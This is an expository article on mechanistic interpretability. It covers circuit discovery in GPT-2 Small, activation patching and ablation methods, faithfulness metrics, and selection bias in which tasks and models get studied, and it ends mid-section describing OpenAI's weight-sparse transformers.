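# Scale and task-coverage limits of mechanistic interpretability studies

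## Circuits, tasks and how an explanation is tested

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that do it. Researchers often compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, although no programmer wrote the numbers inside the network. Every number can be inspected, but none are labelled. Researchers have produced detailed explanations for a modest number of behaviours. They chose these behaviours themselves, most of them are simple, and the models are often small. What we can conclude from these explanations about the rest of a model's behaviour, or about much larger models, depends on how researchers find and test them.

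### The parts of a language model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of being the next token.

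*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack of layers in between as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing itself. Because contributions stay in the sum unless a later part cancels them, a part in layer 2 can pass information directly to a part in layer 9.

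Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each earlier token, takes information from those tokens' streams and adds it to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function and adds the result back. GPT-2 Small, the model in many of the best-known studies, dates from 2019 and has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 heads.

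Researchers draw such a model as a graph whose nodes are parts of the network and whose edges show where one part's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task such as "addition" is a human concept without a formal specification, and that a circuit study replaces it with a dataset of prompts and answers. The circuit explains the model's behaviour on that dataset.

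A circuit's apparent size depends on what counts as a node. In *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025), the graph of GPT-2 has 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output) and 32,491 edges. It has so many edges because each part can read from all earlier parts, and each head has three separate inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies. Splitting the MLPs into single neurons would turn 12 of those nodes into 36,864. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare circuits across levels of detail in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by counting a whole node as all its outgoing edges and a single neuron as a proportional share of them.

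### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The prompts were generated from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The paper measures success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

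A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that match these steps.

- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), four in number, act at the end of the prompt. They pick up that signal and steer later heads away from "John".
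- Name Mover Heads, of which there are three, also act at the end. They attend to the name still in play, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the model's preference for the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when the regular Name Movers are disabled. When the researchers disabled all three regular ones, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

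The full circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 heads (18%), grouped into seven classes. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% of the model because they count each head separately at every token position.

When the researchers disabled every attention head outside the circuit, the logit difference dropped by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But they left every MLP running, and the model could not do the task at all when they removed the MLPs after the first layer. The 87% therefore reflects the 26 heads together with a set of MLPs that nobody had explained. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came about as close to the full model's performance, so a high score does not single out one circuit.

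The researchers also set a harder test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike when the same heads are removed from both. They did when the removed heads were random subsets or whole classes. But a worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

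If the explanation is right and the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while with a matching sentence about John the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that a patient experimenter could have found these prompts without the circuit.

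### Activation patching

The evidence that a given head matters comes from intervening on it. The main technique is activation patching, in which researchers overwrite a part's activity (its activation) during one run of the model with the activity it had in another. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, break it into three runs, which for IOI look like this:

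1. In the clean run, the model processes the Mary-and-John prompt, and the researchers save the activity of every part.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a similar prompt without the crucial information, for instance one with three different names, "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave an apple to".
3. In the patched run, it processes one of the two prompts again, but the researchers replace the activity of a chosen head with the value saved from the other run. Everything downstream of that head then recomputes.

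If the logit difference changes a lot, the head carries information that differs between the two prompts. Researchers repeat this test for every head. Wang and colleagues used a more precise version called path patching, which sends the replaced activity only along direct routes from one head to a chosen target. This let them trace the circuit backwards from the output to the Name Movers, then to the S-Inhibition Heads, and so on.

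What activation patching shows depends on its direction. Putting corrupted activity into the clean run ("noising") shows whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, and putting clean activity into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two imaginary circuits to show why neither test can replace the other. In the first, the output needs both A and B. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, so denoising misses both parts, while noising finds them. In the second, either A or B is enough, so disabling A alone changes nothing and noising misses both parts. The backup heads in IOI behave roughly like the second circuit, and they make the Name Movers look less important than they are.

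The choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts of the model an experiment can detect. The experiment misses parts that behave identically on the original and corrupted prompts, such as one that signals that some name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda add that any results from this method apply only to the prompts in the experiment.

### Ablation

To test a complete circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it at once. This is called ablation, and its several methods remove different things.

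Zero ablation sets a part's activity to zero. It is the crudest choice, since zero has no special meaning inside the network and later parts may depend on a typical nonzero level. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the part's activity with its average over a reference set. Their reference set was prompts with three unrelated names. Averaging removes information that varies across the set, here which name appears, but keeps information that stays constant, here that a name belongs in that position. Resample ablation, the noising form of activation patching, inserts the part's activity from one other prompt, so the value is one the part actually takes on some input.

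Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-ran the IOI test under different settings. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those outside the circuit's specification, also lowered scores. Ablating individual edges instead of whole nodes raised them. With position-specific edges, the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher figures than averaging before calculating the percentage.

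Testing by edges rather than nodes can raise or lower a circuit's score. On a copying task in a different family of models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser test, which keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one such edge in the circuit, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is correct for every task, using as their example a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Both results are correct, but for different tasks. In the IOI case, a researcher who wants to include the mechanism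 that makes the model output a name should use zero ablation, and one who takes that behavior as given should use mean ablation. A claim that a circuit "performs IOI" is therefore incomplete until the ablation is specified, and I have found no way around this in the literature.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. Definitions vary. Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both use

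f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

where m is a measure of performance, usually the average logit difference, G is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and "empty" is the model with every part ablated. Suppose the whole model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit −0.5 (a slight preference for the wrong name) and the circuit 2.7. Then f = (2.7 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of the distance between the empty circuit and the full model. The original IOI study did not subtract a baseline; its formula would give 2.7 / 3.5, or 77%.

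The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.3 would score 1.2, perhaps because the ablation removed parts that work against the right answer, and one with a logit difference of −0.9 would score −0.1. An average can also hide large differences between prompts. A circuit with a logit difference of 5.4 on one prompt and 0 on the next still averages 2.7 and scores 0.8. Miller and colleagues found this kind of variation in the IOI circuit, which matched the model well on average but poorly on many single prompts.

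### Automated discovery

Finding the IOI circuit by hand took many experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual work into three steps: choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric; choose the level of detail; then patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates only the third step. It works from the output back to the input and tries to remove each node's incoming edges one by one by feeding in corrupted activity. If removing an edge shifts the model's output probabilities by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves it out. On the "Greater-Than" task, where GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

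Testing each edge separately is slow, so many later methods estimate the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Others learn a mask that switches off as many edges as possible while preserving the output. According to Rai and colleagues, the scoring methods give each edge a score on each prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and add the highest-ranked edges to the circuit until it reaches a target faithfulness, typically at least 80%. Averaging treats all the prompts as instances of one computation, so these methods return a single circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently.

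The faithfulness target has a large effect on circuit size. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports IOI circuits for a fine-tuned network with 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Reaching 70% faithfulness took 512 edges (1.6% of the graph), 85% took 1,000, 90% took 4,000, and 95% took 16,000, about half of all the edges. A person can study a few dozen edges, perhaps a few hundred, but nobody reads 16,000. A small circuit therefore results partly from choosing to leave the last 10 or 20% unexplained.

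### Neurons, features and superposition

Heads and neurons are convenient nodes because they are already parts of the architecture, but they don't necessarily correspond to single concepts. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

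A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (patterns of internal activity that each stand for one concept) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can do this by giving features directions that are almost at right angles. An active feature then looks like a faint trace of others, but this interference does little harm when features are rarely active together.

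A sparse autoencoder is a second, simple network meant to undo this packing. It is trained to reconstruct the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues used one to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, many of them easier to interpret than the neurons. Such features can serve as the nodes of a circuit, but the circuit is then based on an approximation of the model's activity.

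### From one circuit to a model

Even a well-tested circuit covers one dataset in one model. Any broader use of it rests on two inferences.

Researchers do not choose the tasks they study at random. Wang and colleagues picked indirect object identification (IOI) partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", and Conmy and colleagues note that researchers usually choose clearly defined behaviours because the circuits are easier to interpret. Earlier studies also make a task more convenient to reuse. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) justifies using IOI by noting that success is easy to score and that earlier circuit work is available for comparison. Success on such tasks may be weak evidence about behaviour that no short procedure describes, and circuits can fail even on reworded versions of their own task.

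Circuit studies also extrapolate from the studied model to larger ones. GPT-2 Small was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022, and when Wang and colleagues did a preliminary check of the next larger model, some of the heads that drove the output did not attend to the two names. They defend narrow studies by analogy with model organisms in biology, where discoveries in one species hold for others. But biologists can check whether a mechanism found in the fly also exists in the mouse, and the analogy holds for circuits only as far as someone has made the same check on other tasks and models.

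## What a chosen sample of tasks can support

Suppose researchers have found circuits for four of a model's behaviours, and all four circuits pass their tests. Whether this tells us anything about the model's other behaviours depends on how the researchers selected those four. If they had drawn them at random, we could calculate how far the result extends, though it would not extend far. The calculation does not apply if they chose the four deliberately.

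### Four successes out of four

Call a behaviour analysable if researchers with today's methods would find a circuit for it that passes the usual tests, and let p be the share of a model's behaviours that are not analysable. A task drawn at random then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n such tasks all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability has dropped to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

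p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If analysis succeeds on three randomly chosen tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of the model's behaviours that cannot be analysed is 63%. Even if the share were that high, analysis would succeed on all three tasks about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

| Random tasks, all successful | 95% upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
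| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Studies in this field often test four tasks, as Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues do. Even if current methods scored perfectly on four randomly chosen tasks, they could still fail on half of everything the model does.

The formula assumes that whoever chooses the tasks doesn't know which ones will work. If a model has 1,000 behaviours and only 10 are analysable, p is 99%. A researcher who can spot those ten beforehand will study them and report ten successes out of ten. The same researcher would also report ten out of ten if p were 1%. Because the result is equally likely in both cases, it shows only that at least ten behaviours are analysable.

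The formula also assumes that the draws are independent. Twenty tasks that all amount to copying an earlier word are closer to one draw than to twenty.

A more basic obstacle to random sampling is that nobody has a list of a language model's behaviours to draw from. If we weighted behaviours by how often they occur in ordinary text, routine grammar and spelling would dominate the list, whereas weighting them by potential harm would give us mostly rare behaviours. Task coverage, the share of a model's behaviour that the studied tasks represent, therefore has no definite value until someone specifies the list and its weighting.

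### Selection with invented numbers

Real researchers can't recognise analysable behaviours perfectly, but the bias can still be large. The numbers in this example are invented.

In a hypothetical model, 300 of 1,000 behaviours are analysable. Researchers screen the behaviours for promising ones before committing months to studying any of them. The screen passes 90% of the analysable behaviours (270) and 10% of the rest (70). The researchers study all 340 that passed and find circuits for 270, a success rate of 79%, even though only 30% of the model's behaviours are analysable.

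Using the screen is reasonable, since it more than doubles the return on the researchers' time, but it would be a mistake to treat 79% as an estimate for the whole model.

A reader who knew how often the screen passed analysable behaviours, and how often it passed the others, could correct for it. Without those rates, a 79% success rate is compatible with a wide range of true shares of analysable behaviours. If only 100 of the 1,000 behaviours were analysable, and the screen passed 90 of them along with 24 of the other 900, the success rate would again be 79%.

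Filters also compound. If 90% of the successes among the original 340 behaviours are published but only 20% of the failures, the literature contains 243 successes and 14 failures, and the published success rate rises to 95%.

### The filters that tasks pass through

Nobody knows the real pass rates. The filters themselves are easy to document, because researchers describe most of them in their methods sections.

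Selection first happens when a team looks for a behaviour to study. Redwood Research, the organisation behind the IOI study, published its criteria in 2022 when it asked the public for help finding behaviours of GPT-2 Small. The behaviour should occur in the model's training text, a simple rule should describe it, ideally one that a programmer could write as a Python function, and GPT-2 Small should follow that rule. Acronyms fit well, since the rule after "the Big Government Agency (" is to string together the capital letters. One reader suggested unit conversion, where the text gives a distance in miles and the model has to supply kilometres. This fails the criteria because GPT-2 Small mostly got the format right and the number wrong, though it might be worth knowing what inside the model produces those plausible wrong numbers.

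The model also has to succeed at the task. Rai and colleagues write, "Circuit study is only meaningful for behaviors the model reliably exhibits". Mueller and colleagues apply the same rule in their benchmark and publish the scores. GPT-2 Small, the most studied model in the field, answers 92% of IOI prompts correctly, but 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, 3% of grade-school science questions, and at most 10% of arithmetic problems, so it qualifies for one of the benchmark's four tasks.

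Some studies apply this filter to single prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models, using only the prompt pairs that each model gets right. To check whether this had inflated the results, the researchers repeated the search on the 3,076 pairs that all four models got right, and again found circuits above their faithfulness threshold of 0.85. This suggests that the results don't depend on differences between the models' datasets, but it doesn't test the effect of the filter, because the shared set is even more strictly selected for success. Circuits found this way explain how a model gets things right but not why it makes errors.

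Researchers also exclude cases because of how they are tokenised. Measuring a logit difference is simplest when each possible answer is a single token, so Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, Mueller and colleagues required names that are single tokens in every model they test, and Rai and colleagues restricted their addition problems to single-token numbers. By contrast, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), the original study of the greater-than task, needs years that split into two tokens, so it excludes every year that is a single token in GPT-2. These are the common years: multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century.

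A task can fail this filter for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. On the greater-than task, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports 100% accuracy for GPT-2 Small and 0% for Llama-3-8B, a model more than sixty times its size. Llama-3 splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token. The prompts end after the first two digits of a year, a pattern Llama-3 has presumably never seen, and it continues with blank space. Its 0% score therefore doesn't measure whether it can compare numbers.

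Activation patching also requires a matched partner for each prompt, which is easy to make when a name can be swapped. Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of partner largely defines the task. If the partner replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes telling the right name from a random name. It is hard to see what partner would suit a request to summarise a report or repair a program, because many different answers might be acceptable.

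After that, the circuit has to look clean. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied IOI in GPT-2 Small and varied the choices an analyst has to make, including the search objective, the kind of ablation, the metric, the threshold and the random seed. In 8,279 of 15,840 combinations (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold. If half of all reasonable analyses find no circuit for the field's showcase task, an analyst who tries a few and reports the one that worked has filtered the result, perhaps without noticing. Readers can't see this filtering either. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers guess and test several times before settling on what each part of a circuit does, and that papers usually present only the final description.

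A preference for clean circuits also favours some kinds of task over others. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found compact circuits for tasks with exact mathematical definitions and more spread-out ones for natural-language tasks. Researchers sometimes state the preference explicitly, as when a team at OpenAI chose three circuits to describe in detail because they were simple.

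The last filter is publication. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of published findings about AI models, makes the general complaint that the visible record "reflects what was publishable, not what was learned". *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) collects figures from other fields. In psychology, 96% of standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the outcome. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses. Of 82 papers on machine learning for fluid equations, 93% claimed to beat conventional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons. Comparable figures for circuit studies don't seem to exist, so we can only guess how strong this filter is in interpretability.

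*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) is an example of complete reporting in interpretability. It gives results for all 141 hypotheses tested on models trained on biological data. About 70 clearly failed, 30 were inconclusive and 40 pointed in the hoped-for direction. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest control. If the paper had described only those, every sentence would have been accurate, and readers would have seen a success rate of 100% instead of about 10%. The hypotheses were about geometric structure, not circuits, so the 10% doesn't carry over to circuit studies, but leaving out failures would inflate their apparent success rate too.

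### How narrow the sample is

Tasks that get through all of this tend to be reused. *Interpretability in the Wild* appeared in November 2022, and in October 2026 *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* still tested its methods on IOI, greater-than and acronyms in GPT-2 Small, and on completing code documentation in a four-layer model without MLPs. This reuse has a good reason, since testing whether a method recovers the right circuit requires tasks with a reference circuit to compare against. But more papers on IOI do not add tasks to the sample. Mueller and colleagues warn that repeated work on the same tasks can tune methods to a narrow range of inputs, and they chose two of their four tasks because hardly anyone had studied them. Both of those tasks are multiple-choice, so the answer is still a single letter.

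The best count of task coverage comes from a neighbouring topic, research on what language models know about syntax. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 such papers, 140 of which they class as mechanistic. A single model, BERT from 2018, supplied 30% of the results, and four models supplied 62%. Most papers studied phenomena such as parts of speech and agreement, which are easy to test with existing tools, especially in English. Far fewer studied phenomena that depend on meaning as well as form, such as negation or what a pronoun refers to. The well-studied phenomena are also largely the ones on which models perform best. On BLiMP, a standard English test, median accuracy exceeded 85% for every kind of agreement but stayed below 75% for several categories where syntax and meaning interact. Only 19% of the studies intervened on the model;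 the rest relied on observation.

There seems to be no such count for circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues write that most circuit studies have used deliberately simple tasks and small models such as GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, but they give no figures. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box* that counting is difficult because much of the work appeared on blogs and forums, and many relevant papers never use the word "mechanistic". Their search of the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" in April 2025 found 24 papers. Their table of milestones from 2020 to 2023 names the models studied for ten entries. Three are versions of GPT-2, and four are toy networks or other very small ones, including one trained on moves from the board game Othello. None was a frontier model, even in its own year. However, a list of milestones is selective and favours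 papers that introduced a technique, which people tend to do on small models.

### Samples of models

The choice of model raises the same problem as the choice of task. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes research that describes a single case from research that uses a sample to learn about a population. Interpretability researchers study single models but usually hope to say something about language models in general, so Trott asks what the population is and what would count as a representative sample of it.

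Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, the random numbers it started from, and its training data. Each can change which mechanisms develop. A representative sample would have to vary all three, but the available models don't do this systematically because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. Trott compares this to cognitive science, which for decades drew conclusions about the human mind mainly from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries. A few model families do vary one factor at a time. Pythia, for example, comes in several sizes trained on the same data, and some sizes have repeated runs from different random starts.

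Even with a good sample, researchers would have to decide when two models have the same circuit. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so "layer 9, head 6" doesn't identify the same component in different models. Trott proposes five ways circuits might match.

- Function: parts of both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- Position: the parts occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth, such as halfway up.
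- Development: the parts emerge at a similar point in training, for instance after about two billion tokens.
- Relation: the parts connect to other parts in the same way, as an induction head always depends on a previous-token head.
- Configuration: the parts correspond to similar geometric regions of the models' weights or activity.

Two circuits can match in some of these ways and differ in others. Trott tested heads that attend to the preceding token and found close agreement in development but much less in position. "The IOI circuit also exists in model X" is therefore several claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the rest. Trott regards a match in function as the minimum, but some purposes require more. An engineer who wants to monitor the circuit in a new model has to know where it is, and a match in function doesn't show that.

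Trott also suggests where to look for mechanisms that will generalise. Induction heads have been found in models of many sizes, and Trott attributes this partly to the fact that they track repeated sequences of tokens, which directly helps a model predict the next token, and that researchers did not define them in terms of an abstract human concept. Looking for similar mechanisms is a sensible research strategy, but it adds another filter on what gets studied. Mechanisms chosen because they are likely to recur will recur more often than average, so results from them will overstate how well circuit findings generalise overall.

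If software can find the circuits in each new model, researchers don't have to extrapolate from GPT-2. They would still be studying a chosen sample of tasks, though, because today's automated methods start from a task and a dataset that a person supplies. Trott argues that they would also still need a theory to make sense of thousands of separate results and to say in what respects two models are alike.

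### The streetlight objection

Sharkey and colleagues use the term "streetlight interpretability" for the habit of studying tasks because they are simple to define and analyse. They argue that this gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find the circuit for an arbitrary task. The term refers to an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he dropped them elsewhere, because the light is better there. The criticism comes from inside the field, since the review's many co-authors include Conmy, Heimersheim, Miller, Nanda and Geiger, who have all worked on circuits. However, the review is a synthesis and need not reflect each author's views.

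Researchers describe their criteria for choosing tasks openly, so there is little dispute that the tasks are unrepresentative. Sharkey and colleagues say that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well, but they cite only one project, so we don't know how much harder other tasks are. We should expect evidence to be this scarce if researchers seldom try such tasks and seldom publish the failures.

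The review also points out that people define the tasks, and a network need not divide up its work in the same way. A better choice of tasks would not remove this problem. In IOI, for example, the rule "output the name that occurs only once" works on the study's templates, but it is not a general method for finding indirect objects. For "Carla was thirsty. Anna noticed Carla and told Ben, so Ben gave a drink to", the sensible completion is "Carla", but the rule gives "Anna". Although the task's name suggests a general ability to identify indirect objects, a circuit that implements this rule explains the model's behaviour only on sentences built so that the rule succeeds.

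Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and argue that the successes are exceptions in a programme that will mostly fail. They say large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind would take up perhaps a kilobyte. They argue that if so much compression were possible, nobody would have needed such a large model. The compression would also discard the long tail of unusual cases, where safety problems often arise. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

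Hinton's remark applies to how researchers choose tasks. Redwood's ideal was a behaviour that a short program could reproduce, but people train neural networks mainly for jobs where nobody can write such a program. The point about unusual cases also has support, since the IOI circuit matched GPT-2 Small well on average but badly on many individual prompts. The compression argument is weaker. It shows that nobody will fit a whole frontier model into a paragraph, but a circuit is meant to explain one behaviour, and a large collection of small explanations could be useful even if nobody read all of it.

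Hendrycks and Hiscott also accuse the field of cherry-picking. Their example is feature visualisation, in which researchers generate an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The published images can be striking, but Hendrycks and Hiscott note that images that aren't hand-picked are often abstract and hard to match to any human concept. This selection happens within a study, after the choice of task, and it gets worse as models grow. Suppose a test for whether a neuron represents some concept has a 5% false positive rate. Applied to the 36,864 MLP neurons of GPT-2 Small, it would produce more than 1,800 false positives, enough for researchers to fill a paper with convincing examples. The usual protections are to state how many candidates the researchers examined, to raise the standard of proof accordingly, or to show a random sample next to the best cases.

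Hendrycks and Hiscott list five disappointing lines of work to support their verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". One, a months-long study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, produced a partial explanation that held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The list is also a chosen sample, so it shows that interpretability methods can fail but, like a list of four picked successes, can't show how often they do.

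### The case for starting with simple systems

Defenders of small models and simple tasks can concede nearly all of this, because their best arguments don't rely on the sample being representative.

In a small enough system, researchers can find out whether an explanation is right, because they know what the network should compute and can sometimes trace everything it does compute. This makes simple systems well suited to testing the methods themselves. Without their tiny transformer, Miller and colleagues would have had two conflicting ablation results and no way to judge between them.

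Even on a simple task, researchers can also find an algorithm they didn't expect. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this method only afterwards. The backup heads in IOI were another surprise.

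Some conclusions do not need a random sample. One example is enough to show that something is possible, and one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. A failure on a chosen task can even be stronger evidence against a method than a failure on a random one. Wang and colleagues selected IOI because they expected to be able to explain it, and their circuit still failed the hardest completeness test. If a method leaves gaps on a task picked to suit it, there is little reason to expect fewer gaps elsewhere. Success on a chosen task is weaker evidence than success on a random one, and we should discount it more the harder the researchers looked for a task that would produce it.

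The defence is weaker when people use it to support claims about large models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that knowledge might transfer from toy models to the most capable ones if the universality hypothesis holds, meaning that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. The argument depends on that hypothesis, and studying more toy models can't settle whether it holds. Researchers have to look for the same mechanism in the larger model, as they did with induction heads.

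How much coverage is enough depends on the purpose. Sharkey and colleagues note that monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour may require understanding it only on a narrow range of inputs, whereas formally verifying a model could require understanding it on all of them. A single circuit could be enough for a developer who wants to detect one known type of failure, provided it is the right circuit and has been tested on the inputs the model receives in use. A developer who wants to rule out unknown failures needs evidence about the behaviours that the filters excluded.

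## Twenty hand-built tasks in weight-sparse models

To get small, readable circuits, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed how they trained their models and chose tasks that tend to produce such circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models in which nearly all weights are zero, wrote 20 simple tasks, and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. Twenty tasks is a large suite for a field where four is common, and the team traced some of the circuits down to single weights.

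### Training a model with few connections

Each number in a token's residual stream has a fixed place, called a channel. In a dense model, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel, so the model can spread one concept across many channels and use one neuron for several purposes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the sparse alternative as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept across many channels.

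The models are close to GPT-2 in design, and most have 8 layers and 2,048 channels. Training is standard except that after every update, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, and a zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The model starts dense, and the fraction of weights it keeps shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team also limited activity so that only about a quarter of the nodes are active at any time.

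The training text was Python code that other OpenAI models generated. Of its 35 billion tokens, 10 billion came from especially simple and repetitive code, which Gao and colleagues included in the hope of seeing interesting circuits in small models. This is sensible for a first test, but it means the training data already favored easy explanations before anyone had written a task.

The models also contain one dense part, a table that raises or lowers the score of each possible next token according to the current one. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. The table is simple to understand, and it stores common pairs of tokens so that the sparse weights don't have to.

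### The tasks

Each task gives the model some Python code and two candidates for the next token. These are eight of the 20:

| The model has to | The answer depends on |
|---|---|
| close a string with a single or a double quote | which kind of quote opened it |
| close a list with one bracket or two | whether the list is inside another list |
| follow a variable name with `.add` or `+=` | whether the variable holds a set or a string |
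| open a file for reading or for writing | the file's name |
| continue a loop with `in` or a colon | whether it is a "for" or a "while" loop |
| write `enumerate` or `range` | whether the loop has two variables or one |
| give a function argument a default value or end the list | whether the earlier arguments had defaults |
| complete the swap `x, y = y,` with `x` | which variable is still missing |

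The 20 tasks amount to fewer than 20 independent tests because many of them are similar. At least seven involve predicting whether a colon comes next, and two are versions of the set-or-string problem, one with varying variable names and one with a fixed name.

The study measures how large a circuit has to be to do each task. It doesn't count successes and failures, because if the model can do a task, a large enough circuit will always do it too.

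### Pruning a model down to a circuit

The nodes here are much smaller than those in the IOI circuit, which are whole attention heads. Each node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

Testing every combination of nodes is impossible, so Gao and colleagues train a set of switches:

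1. They attach a switch to every node. When a switch is off, the node keeps its average activity over the training text, whatever the prompt. The same switches apply to all prompts and all token positions.
2. They run the model on pairs of task prompts and adjust the switches to minimise L + λk, where L is the loss on the task, k is the number of nodes switched on, and λ sets the price of each extra node. The model's own weights stay fixed. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm borrows the gradient of a smooth curve.
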